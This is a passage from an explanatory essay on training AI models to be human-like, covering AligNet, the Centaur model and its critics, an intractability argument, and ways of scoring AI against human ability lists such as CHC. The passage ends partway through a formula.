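where S₁ is the similarity of dog and lizard, S₂ that of lizard and fern, and S₃ that of dog and fern. If these are 2, 1 and 0, the probability is 7.39/11.11, or 67%, and the fern is probably the odd one out. The researchers fitted the probabilities to an estimate of how divided people would be, so the teacher also learned which choices are hard. It went from matching 44% of people's choices to 62%, where guessing gives 33% and the noise ceiling is 67%.

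The teacher then judged about ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, each with two pictures from one group of similar images and a third from another. The researchers called the resulting dataset AligNet. Finally, they fine-tuned several other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities as the teacher, with a penalty for changing their parameters too much.

The students became much more like people after training. For one student, ViT-B, the correlation with people's distances on an older set of pictures rose from 0.06 to 0.75. On new questions about broad categories, it agreed with the majority of people 68% of the time, up from 36%. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the model predicted the typical answer better than a typical person did. The students also became less certain on questions that took people longer to answer.

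The models also improved at some ordinary tasks. When they learned new categories from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and test. All the models improved on tests in which they learn a category from some of its members and are then tested on others, such as dogs of unfamiliar breeds. On photographs chosen because they mislead models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

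However, SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, and drawings or sculptures of objects. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, improved little or got worse on such robustness tests. When the researchers fine-tuned students directly on the THINGS answers, without the teacher, the students nearly always became worse at learning from one picture.

As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been adjusted to human judgements. The unadjusted teacher produced most of the improvement in learning from a single picture, and the adjusted teacher added a small but statistically significant gain. Human data made a larger difference to human-likeness, since ViT-B's correlation with people's distances reached only 0.44 with the unadjusted teacher.

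The small extra gain is evidence that human-like distances can be useful. A model that places lizards with other animals can learn the category "animal" from a single picture of a lizard. But this grouping helps because lizards are animals, and a developer might get the same benefit from a biology textbook.

Other kinds of human data have given mixed results. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked in ClickMe, and the networks then predicted the activity of monkeys' nerve cells better. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model directly on brain recordings, which raised its average brain-prediction score only from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its object-recognition accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. For language models, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites a study that steered models along directions shared between their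 internal states and brain scans, which raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 13 points.

Training a model on similarity judgements changes which pictures it places close together, but doesn't determine how it works out where to place them. Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models had previously learned from different data for different purposes, and their distances between pictures differed widely. After the training, their distances were much alike. Even a network with no earlier training learned to pick the odd one out almost as well as the others, although it remained far worse at learning new categories from one picture. Networks can evidently arrive at similar distances from very different starting points, and people may arrive at them in yet another way. A test like the one in Glasgow could narrow the possibilities. Researchers would change the lizard's shape, colour and background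 separately, and see whether the same changes move it away from the dog for both the model and people.

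## Training models on human behaviour

Besides similarity judgements, developers can train a model on trial-by-trial records of what people chose in psychology experiments. The best-known model trained on such records is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Most cognitive models cover a single kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. Binz and colleagues wanted one model that could predict behaviour in any experiment a researcher can describe in words. They saw such a model as a step towards the unified theory of the mind that Allen Newell had called for in 1990.

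### Building Centaur

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote the experiments by hand as text, so they could include only experiments that can be described in words. Each participant's session became one document, which begins with the instructions and then describes every trial and the key the person pressed. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. In one task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C. In a typical record, the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, then pressed B again and won a point. In other tasks, people choose between lotteries, remember letters, or learn to predict the weather from tarot cards.

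Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters alone and added small matrices, called low-rank adapters, beside the existing ones. If X is the input to a layer and W is the layer's original matrix, the new output is

output = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the added matrices and α sets how much they count. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. L₁ then has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 131,072 numbers together. Training can therefore shift the layer's output in only eight independent directions. Over the whole network, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

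The loss is the one from pre-training, but the software adds it up only over the keys people pressed:

loss = −Σ log p(the person's choice | the instructions and the session so far).

Predicting the instructions or the payoffs earns nothing, and a foolish choice counts as much as a sensible one.

### New participants and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per choice, so lower is better.

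| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

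The new cover story was for the two-step task, and it replaced the spaceships Centaur had seen in training with magic carpets. In the spaceship version, the participant picks one of two ships, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. Each ship has a planet it usually flies to, but about 30% of the time it goes to the other one. Suppose a ship makes one of these unusual trips and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the same ship again. Someone who keeps track of where the ships usually go will switch to the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists call the first way of learning model-free and the second model-based.

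The third test used a slot-machine task with three options. Psych-101 contained such tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model, fitted to a two-option task, transferred badly. It scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 that guessing evenly among three options would give. The last test used logical reasoning questions based on an American law school entrance exam, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data. In five of six further experiments, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games, Centaur predicted people significantly better than Llama did.

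As a control, they tested three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions. None predicted people's behaviour better than the original did, so the gain came from the human data and not from fine-tuning as such.

In all these tests, Centaur was given the person's real earlier choices and predicted only the next one. Playing a whole session is harder, because the model's own choices then become the history and small errors can build up. Centaur also did well at this. On one slot-machine task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. On the two-step task, its simulated players included model-free learners, model-based learners and mixtures of the two, much as real participants do. In a third experiment, people had predicted the moves of other players in economic games, and had found human players easier to predict than an artificial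 one. Centaur was right about the human players 64% of the time and about the artificial one 35%.

Centaur has an advantage in the comparison with cognitive models because it can adjust to each participant, and this may account for some of its lead. Its input includes the session so far, so its predictions can change if someone turns out to be unusually cautious. Binz and colleagues fitted a single set of parameters for each cognitive model and applied it to every new participant.

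### Response times and brain activity

Centaur also predicted how long people took to respond. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. Binz and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in each model's predictions and compared it with nearly four million response times. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'.

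Da Pelo and colleagues object that this result repeats the earlier one. If Hick's law holds, any model that correctly predicts people's choice probabilities will also predict how long they hesitate. Centaur doesn't hesitate, since it uses the same amount of computation on an easy choice as on a hard one. The objection seems correct, so the response times are no further evidence about Centaur's process.

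Binz and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They used regressions to predict activity in each brain region from each model's internal states, and Centaur's states gave better predictions than Llama's in every layer they compared. The predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur did well there because it is good at predicting which key people will press. Orr and colleagues ask whether that explains all of Centaur's improvement over Llama. If so, the scans measure people's choices a second time and give no evidence about how people make them.

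A second set of scans came from five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation with their brain activity was on average 0.007 higher than Llama's across layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013, P = 0.045), but the difference was not significant in any single layer. The test's main purpose was to check that training on experiments had not damaged the model's match with the brain in an unrelated task. The result supports that, but it is very weak evidence that Centaur became more brain-like.

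Da Pelo and colleagues instead asked ordinary language models to write down activity values for 14 brain regions at each decision. They report high correlations between these values and real scans. But they had given the models an example of a human activity pattern, so the result mainly shows how easily such correlations can arise.

### Using Centaur to find a simpler model

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a model that people can interpret, although Centaur itself is no easier to interpret than any other large network. In an existing study they used, fewer than 100 participants chose between two products. Four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%, had rated each product positive or negative. The original researchers had considered three strategies: weighting each rating by the expert's reliability, counting the positive ratings, or following the most reliable expert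 who preferred one product.

Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break a tie. They turned this into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2 × (number of adjustable parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood of the choices),

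where lower is better. The tie-breaking model scored 181.7, better than any of the original three strategies. Centaur scored 72.5, so much of what the tie-breaking model missed was predictable.

They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. People had been choosing the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert preferred it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture:

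score = σ × (r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/4 + r₄/8) + (1 − σ) × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄),

where r₁ is 1 if the most reliable expert approves and 0 otherwise, and so on down to r₄. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a person favours the reliable experts over a simple count.

Suppose the first and fourth experts approve of product A, and the second, third and fourth approve of product B. B wins the count by 3 to 2, so the strict rule always picks B. A wins the weighted part by 1.125 to 0.875, and scores higher in the mixture for anyone whose σ is above 0.8. This model scored 71.7, practically the same as Centaur, with only σ and a noise parameter to adjust for each person. It also changed the conclusion of the comparison, which had previously favoured weighting every rating by reliability.

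This is the best argument for building something like Centaur even if it explains nothing by itself. Centaur let the researchers estimate how predictable the choices were and find the ones their model got wrong. Previously, they would have needed a very large data set for each experiment. But this is a single example, and the researchers spotted the pattern themselves. Other methods may work as well. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites one in which language models write readable cognitive models as computer code, and some of those cognitive models matched or beat Centaur.

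### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Someone who has pressed B nine times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without knowing what B does. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when they gave it the choices without the task, and that it did worse in other tests where they removed the history of choices.

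Some of Binz and colleagues' results support this. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later rewards, Centaur predicted people better than the estimated noise ceiling, which should be the best possible score. This was possible because the usual estimate ignores any link between one choice and the next. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice separately, without the history of earlier choices, it only equalled the cognitive models and reached about half of the ceiling, so its lead in these two experiments depended on the history.

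It is reasonable for a model to use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones. Someone who has turned down twenty gambles, for example, is probably cautious. The problem arises when researchers attribute the model's success to an understanding of the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they kept only the choices. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J whenever the symbol that precedes a choice appeared, regardless of the rest of the text. A model that obeyed would always answer J and would predict people's choices very badly.

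Centaur did significantly worse in all three versions than with the original text. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the false instruction, and on two of the four with only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

Press accounts have misreported this experiment. Liu and Ding's instruction concerned the letter J, and they scored how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

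The test with only the choices is the most damaging, because nothing in the text described a task. In the other two versions, the trial records revealed much of the task. For example, in one of the four tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden. The record includes a description of each tree's leaves and branches and the number of points planting it would have earned, so an attentive reader could work out the rules without instructions.

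The false instruction is also an odd test of understanding, because Centaur's job was to predict a participant who, according to the record, kept ignoring the instruction. Someone who understood the instruction would expect that participant to go on ignoring it. Liu and Ding accept that their result does not invalidate the general approach. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute it, but enough to shift the burden of proof.

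Oh and Gobet examined the same problem on a larger scale. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed different parts of the text across 27 experiments. In the most informative condition, they kept the layout of each trial but replaced what participants saw and won with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than guessing, whereas the change should have had little effect on a model that relied on the pattern of key presses.

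This is good evidence that models trained on Psych-101 use the content of the trials, but it isn't conclusive about Centaur, because Oh and Gobet did not test it this way. The placeholders also made the text unlike anything in the training data, and a score below chance suggests that they pushed the models towards wrong predictions as well as removing information. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Liu and Ding chose the tasks with Centaur's largest advantage, which may be the ones where history helps most.

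Oh and Gobet also found that most of Centaur's size was unnecessary for predicting how new people behave in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when given larger adapters. Size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, where only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model tested without fine-tuning. A researcher therefore cannot assume that training on Psych-101 will help with an unfamiliar experiment.

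### Similar scores without the training

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether a system could match Centaur without training on human choices. They let five newer language models consult a file describing the rewards as they played the two-step task. They asked each model for the same decision 150 times and counted how often it chose what a person had chosen. The average losses ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. Centaur's published loss was 0.51, and the cognitive model's was 0.61.

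These scores are close, but the models had information that participants could learn only by trial and error. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the reward information for the current trial, two of the models rose to 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated the probabilities differently from Binz and colleagues and used only 300 decisions, and they warn against reading the comparison too strictly. The experiment shows that a system can come close to human choices on this task by looking up the rewards, which is not how people learn them, but it does not show that ordinary language models can replace Centaur.

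### The ascription fallacy

That result is meant to illustrate the ascription fallacy, in which a researcher takes human-level performance as a sign of human-like mechanisms and then uses a theory about people to explain the machine.

Psychologists explain people's choices in the two-step task, for example, as a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, and Centaur's simulated players show the same mixture. Concluding from this that Centaur has two learning systems would be a fallacy. Counting Centaur as new evidence that people have them would be worse, because Centaur learned the pattern from people.

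Da Pelo and colleagues think Centaur's agreement with people is easily mistaken for evidence that it works the way they do. Its training directly rewards this agreement, so it is unsurprising. A correlation with brain activity can also arise because the person and the model are responding to the same task, even if they have nothing else in common.

To judge a model by more than its output, they use the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which combines three scores between 0 and 1:

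plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × match with human performance.

For structure, they derived four requirements from theories of how people do the two-step task. A model should update its estimates after each reward, plan using knowledge of where each ship tends to go, hold information in memory between steps, and have a memory as limited as a person's. They judged that Centaur met only the third requirement, which carried a sixth of the weight in the structure score. Centaur scored 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for match, and its overall score was 0.42.

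The score of 0.42 is less objective than it looks. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for learning from rewards because its parameters stay fixed during the task. But language models can adapt to what they read without changing their parameters, as GPT-3 did when it learned from examples in its prompt. They also gave Centaur no credit for planning because its design has no explicit planning component. Training can produce components that nobody designed, so finding out whether Centaur plans as people do would mean examining the trained network. The warning about the fallacy is sound either way, since neither Centaur's designers nor its critics have established how it makes its choices.

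### Prediction without explanation

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur is not a theory because it has no stated mechanism. When a theory of memory makes a bad prediction, psychologists learn that some part of the theory is wrong. A bad prediction from Centaur could come from the training data, the adapters, the design of the network or some of its 70 billion parameters, and psychologists would not know which. The error would not count against any belief about the mind, so Orr and colleagues call Centaur "not even wrong", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

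They also point out that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. In one experiment, people watched coloured signals and pressed a key for one colour but not the other. Centaur read sentences stating which colour had appeared. Nobody has tested people on the written version, and they might behave quite differently when reading about colours instead of reacting to them. Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, but none was based on an architecture such as ACT-R or Soar, the existing candidates for a unified theory.

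Part of this dispute is about how much Binz and colleagues claimed. Their 2024 preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*, called Centaur the first model of its kind. In their 2025 article, they described turning it into a unified theory as the next step for future research. Orr and colleagues acknowledge this change. They also praise Psych-101 and recommend developing Centaur as a tool for prediction.

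Jeffrey Bowers, who had made a similar case against neural networks as models of vision, objects that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. Bowers said that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to report a reaction time of one millisecond.

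The digits are the more serious problem. Psych-101 includes an experiment on memory for digits, and Centaur predicted people's answers in it better than the cognitive model did. It had evidently learned how people perform on lists of ordinary length without acquiring anything like the memory limit that makes them fail. A researcher could rely on it for lists like those in the training data, but it would badly mislead them about much longer ones. The reaction time matters less, because Centaur only wrote a number as text and didn't measure anything.

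### Replies and successors

Live Science asked Centaur's makers, Binz and colleagues, about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no answer when it published. In their 2026 study of post-training, Binz and colleagues partly answered the charge that Centaur had merely learned the habits of one data set. They tested it on experiments from the study's collection, Psych-201, that were not in its training data. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the model it started from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that the training transfers to new tasks, but it doesn't address the complaints about mechanism or human limits.

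Psych-201 has about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101. It includes more studies of children and of people outside the West, and it records details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers. Binz and colleagues had hoped these details would help a model capture differences between individuals, but so far they have not. Adding them to the prompt changed predictions of individual choices by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, even in developmental studies, where age is known to matter. A person's earlier choices in the same session appear to be far more useful for prediction than a description of the person.

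Other groups have applied the method to social science. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American studies, which an AI agent converted into a common format. Those studies used nationally representative samples, unlike much of the psychology research in Psych-101. In November 2026, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* added results from management and psychology journals. Its developers tested the model on studies that were entirely absent from the training data, which is harder than testing it on new participants from studies it was trained on.

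### Whether learning to be human-like is computationally possible

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make a much more general objection. They argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time grows too fast for any realistic machine. If a method takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies the work by 8. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same change multiplies the work by about a million billion, an increase that faster computers would hardly offset.

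Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in any situation, free of errors, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here, s is a situation whose description has size n, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, the program has to do only slightly better than 1%. The learning method may also fail much of the time, provided its chance of success is not negligible.

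The theorem is that no efficient method can do this for every possible set of examples unless every problem in a class called NP has an efficient method that uses random choices. NP problems are those whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as fitting hundreds of exams into a timetable without clashes. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems have no efficient method, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

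The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem already known to be hard on this assumption. The input to that problem is a stream of examples, each a string of symbols labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the problem is to find out which. The proof treats the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour, and gives the examples to Ingenia's supposed method. The labels are predictable if the method returns a program that beats chance on fresh examples, and unpredictable if it repeatedly fails to. An efficient way of making human-like AI would therefore also solve the hard problem efficiently.

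Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the systems engineers can build in the near future will be at best "decoys", which look human-like but are not. They do not deny that thinking is a form of computation, but they object to the inference that people can therefore build a copy of it by training on data. Instead, they want cognitive scientists to use computation to state and test theories.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no method works efficiently on all possible sets of examples, including ones constructed to be as hard as possible. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, which may be much easier. If people always pressed whichever key lit up, for instance, any beginner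 could write a program to learn that, and the theorem would still be true. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour itself is among the hard cases. They would also have to account for each learning method being better suited to some patterns than to others.

This objection seems decisive against the claim that the theorem rules out human-like AI. A defender could correctly answer that nobody has shown human behaviour as a whole to be easy to learn, and that engineers have no right to assume it is, but that leaves the question to experiment. Centaur is relevant because the theorem sets such a low bar. Centaur predicts the behaviour of new participants, and of people in several new tasks, well above chance, so an existing method can learn at least some patterns in human behaviour in five days. Psych-101 covers only short tasks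 that fit into text, usually with a few keys to choose from, so it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to learn what people do in the rest of their lives.

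## Scoring AI systems against lists of human abilities

A company that buys software for one job can test it on that job, whether or not it thinks as people do. Testing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds, is harder because someone has to decide what to test. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted.

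Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human ability tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

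Some researchers base their tests of AI systems on the lists of human abilities that psychologists have been compiling for more than a century. A system may pass such a test by any method, so the test measures whether the system is human-level, not whether it is human-like. But the lists come from studying people, and the reasons for their categories may not apply to machines.

### From test scores to abilities

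Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the approach to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that all the tests draw on a single general ability, which he called g. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved quantities called factors. If g were the only thing the tests had in common, then

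correlation between tests i and k = λᵢ × λₖ,

where λ is a test's loading, or how strongly its scores depend on g. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.4.

Suppose a group of people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, picture puzzles and number series. Vocabulary and knowledge scores correlate at 0.7, puzzles and series at 0.6, and every other pair at 0.4. A single factor cannot produce these correlations. If it did, each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor, so 0.7 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.4 would both equal the product of all four loadings. But the first is 0.42 and the second is 0.16.

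Two factors fit the correlations. Vocabulary and knowledge load on the first at 0.84 (the square root of 0.7), and puzzles and series load on the second at 0.77. For the remaining correlations to be 0.4, the two factors must correlate at 0.4/(0.84 × 0.77), or 0.62. Psychologists would probably call the first factor comprehension-knowledge and the second fluid reasoning, and many would take the correlation between them as a sign of g.

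Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC, extends this reasoning to hundreds of studies. It is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, whose work Kevin McGrew did much to combine. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's version, including reaction time and smell, and counts over 80 narrow ones.

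### What psychometricians dispute

Carroll believed in g, the general factor at the top of the hierarchy, and Horn did not. Few psychologists doubt that people's scores on different tests correlate, but they disagree about the cause. According to Krakauer, one factor accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a typical set of tests, and the g from one set correlates at more than 0.95 with the g from another.

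Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that scores on different tests correlate because the samples overlap. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. Either account could explain the correlations without any general ability, in which case g would summarize people's scores rather than cause them.

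Psychometricians also disagree about the broad abilities. In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* (2019), Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom questioned the evidence for the theory and for using it to interpret individuals' scores. One of their concerns was that scores for broad abilities may add little information beyond the general score.

Factor analysis is also limited to finding abilities on which people differ. If every adult can tell a cup from a dog, everyone gets full marks on a test of it, the scores correlate with nothing, and no factor appears. This matters more for machines than for people, because a list made this way may leave out abilities that all people share and some machines lack.

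### Ten components at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has McGrew among its 33 authors, is the best-known attempt to turn CHC into a test for AI. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking, and it calls CHC the best-supported model of human intelligence. The test leaves out smell, touch and movement because it covers mental rather than physical abilities. It also splits long-term memory, a single broad ability in CHC, into storage and retrieval. Each of the resulting ten components contributes up to 10 points.

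| Component | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define an economic term | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
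| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on storage because its parameters were fixed after training, so it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. GPT-5 also got none of the four retrieval points for avoiding invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on one hallucination test, while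 Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested. A typical graduate would score lower. A lawyer who had forgotten all calculus, for example, would lose two points for that alone. Without knowing how ordinary educated adults score, nobody can tell how far below them GPT-5's 57% was.

They also specified tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can use the best test available at the time to judge whether a system does a task. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

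Both sets of scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, a co-author, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja thought storage needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, and expected ordinary engineering to solve the remaining problems, later adding that newer models had increased this confidence.

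### How the total depends on the arithmetic

Adding up the components lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with no long-term memory should not count as general however good its mathematics is. The proposed remedy is a family of averages,

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p),

where each s is a component's score out of 100 and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, and at p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

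GPT-5's scores have an ordinary average of 57 but a geometric mean of zero, because one of them is zero. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16, using an earlier version of the scores that averaged 58 and replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. With the current scores, the result is 15 if the replacement is a millionth of full marks and 39 if it is 1%. Making the replacement a thousand times smaller halves the result, so the figure depends heavily on a number chosen only to keep the geometric mean above zero.

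Fourati's preferred measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. In support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a model's score on a test depends on how hard the questions are, and easier puzzles would have produced scores closer to 58%.

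Most of the drop comes from one component, memory storage. GPT-5's other nine scores have an ordinary average of 63 and a geometric mean of 58, so the unevenness among them lowers the result by only five points. Raising storage from 0% to 30% would add three points to the ordinary average of all ten but lift the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Combining storage and retrieval into one component, as CHC does, would have the same effect on the geometric mean without any change to GPT-5.

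Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects instead to giving every component the same weight. A slow system can still learn over time, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds would weight each ability by how central it is, using

weight = λ × (share based on g-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share based on which abilities others depend on),

with λ between 0.6 and 0.9. In an example set of weights, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed only 6%.

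Long-term storage gets 7%, less than the 10% Reynolds criticises. With these weights GPT-5 would score 64%, seven points more than before, even though it has no long-term memory. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and open to revision, but any weights taken from people would have the same problem. The loadings reflect how strongly abilities correlate among people, all of whom have some long-term memory, so they cannot show how much a mind would lose by having none.

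| How GPT-5's scores are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% |
| Ordinary average, with long-term memory as one component | 61% |
| Reynolds' example weights | 64% |
| Fourati's measure (earlier scores) | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |
| Geometric mean, with long-term memory as one component | 54% |

The best way to combine the scores depends on the purpose. Multiplying makes sense when a task needs every component, as when an assistant has to remember last week's instructions, understand a chart and write a reply. Averaging makes sense for a system that will do many separate jobs, most of which need only a few of the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

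Reynolds also wants to know whether abilities last. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology, where a species is sometimes defined as a cluster of traits together with the mechanisms that keep them together, such as interbreeding. On this view intelligence includes whatever keeps a person's abilities working under stress, so testing a system once is not enough. Reynolds proposes to repeat the whole test under changed conditions, such as after a delay or without a search tool, and to calculate

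profile stability = (1 + r) / 2,

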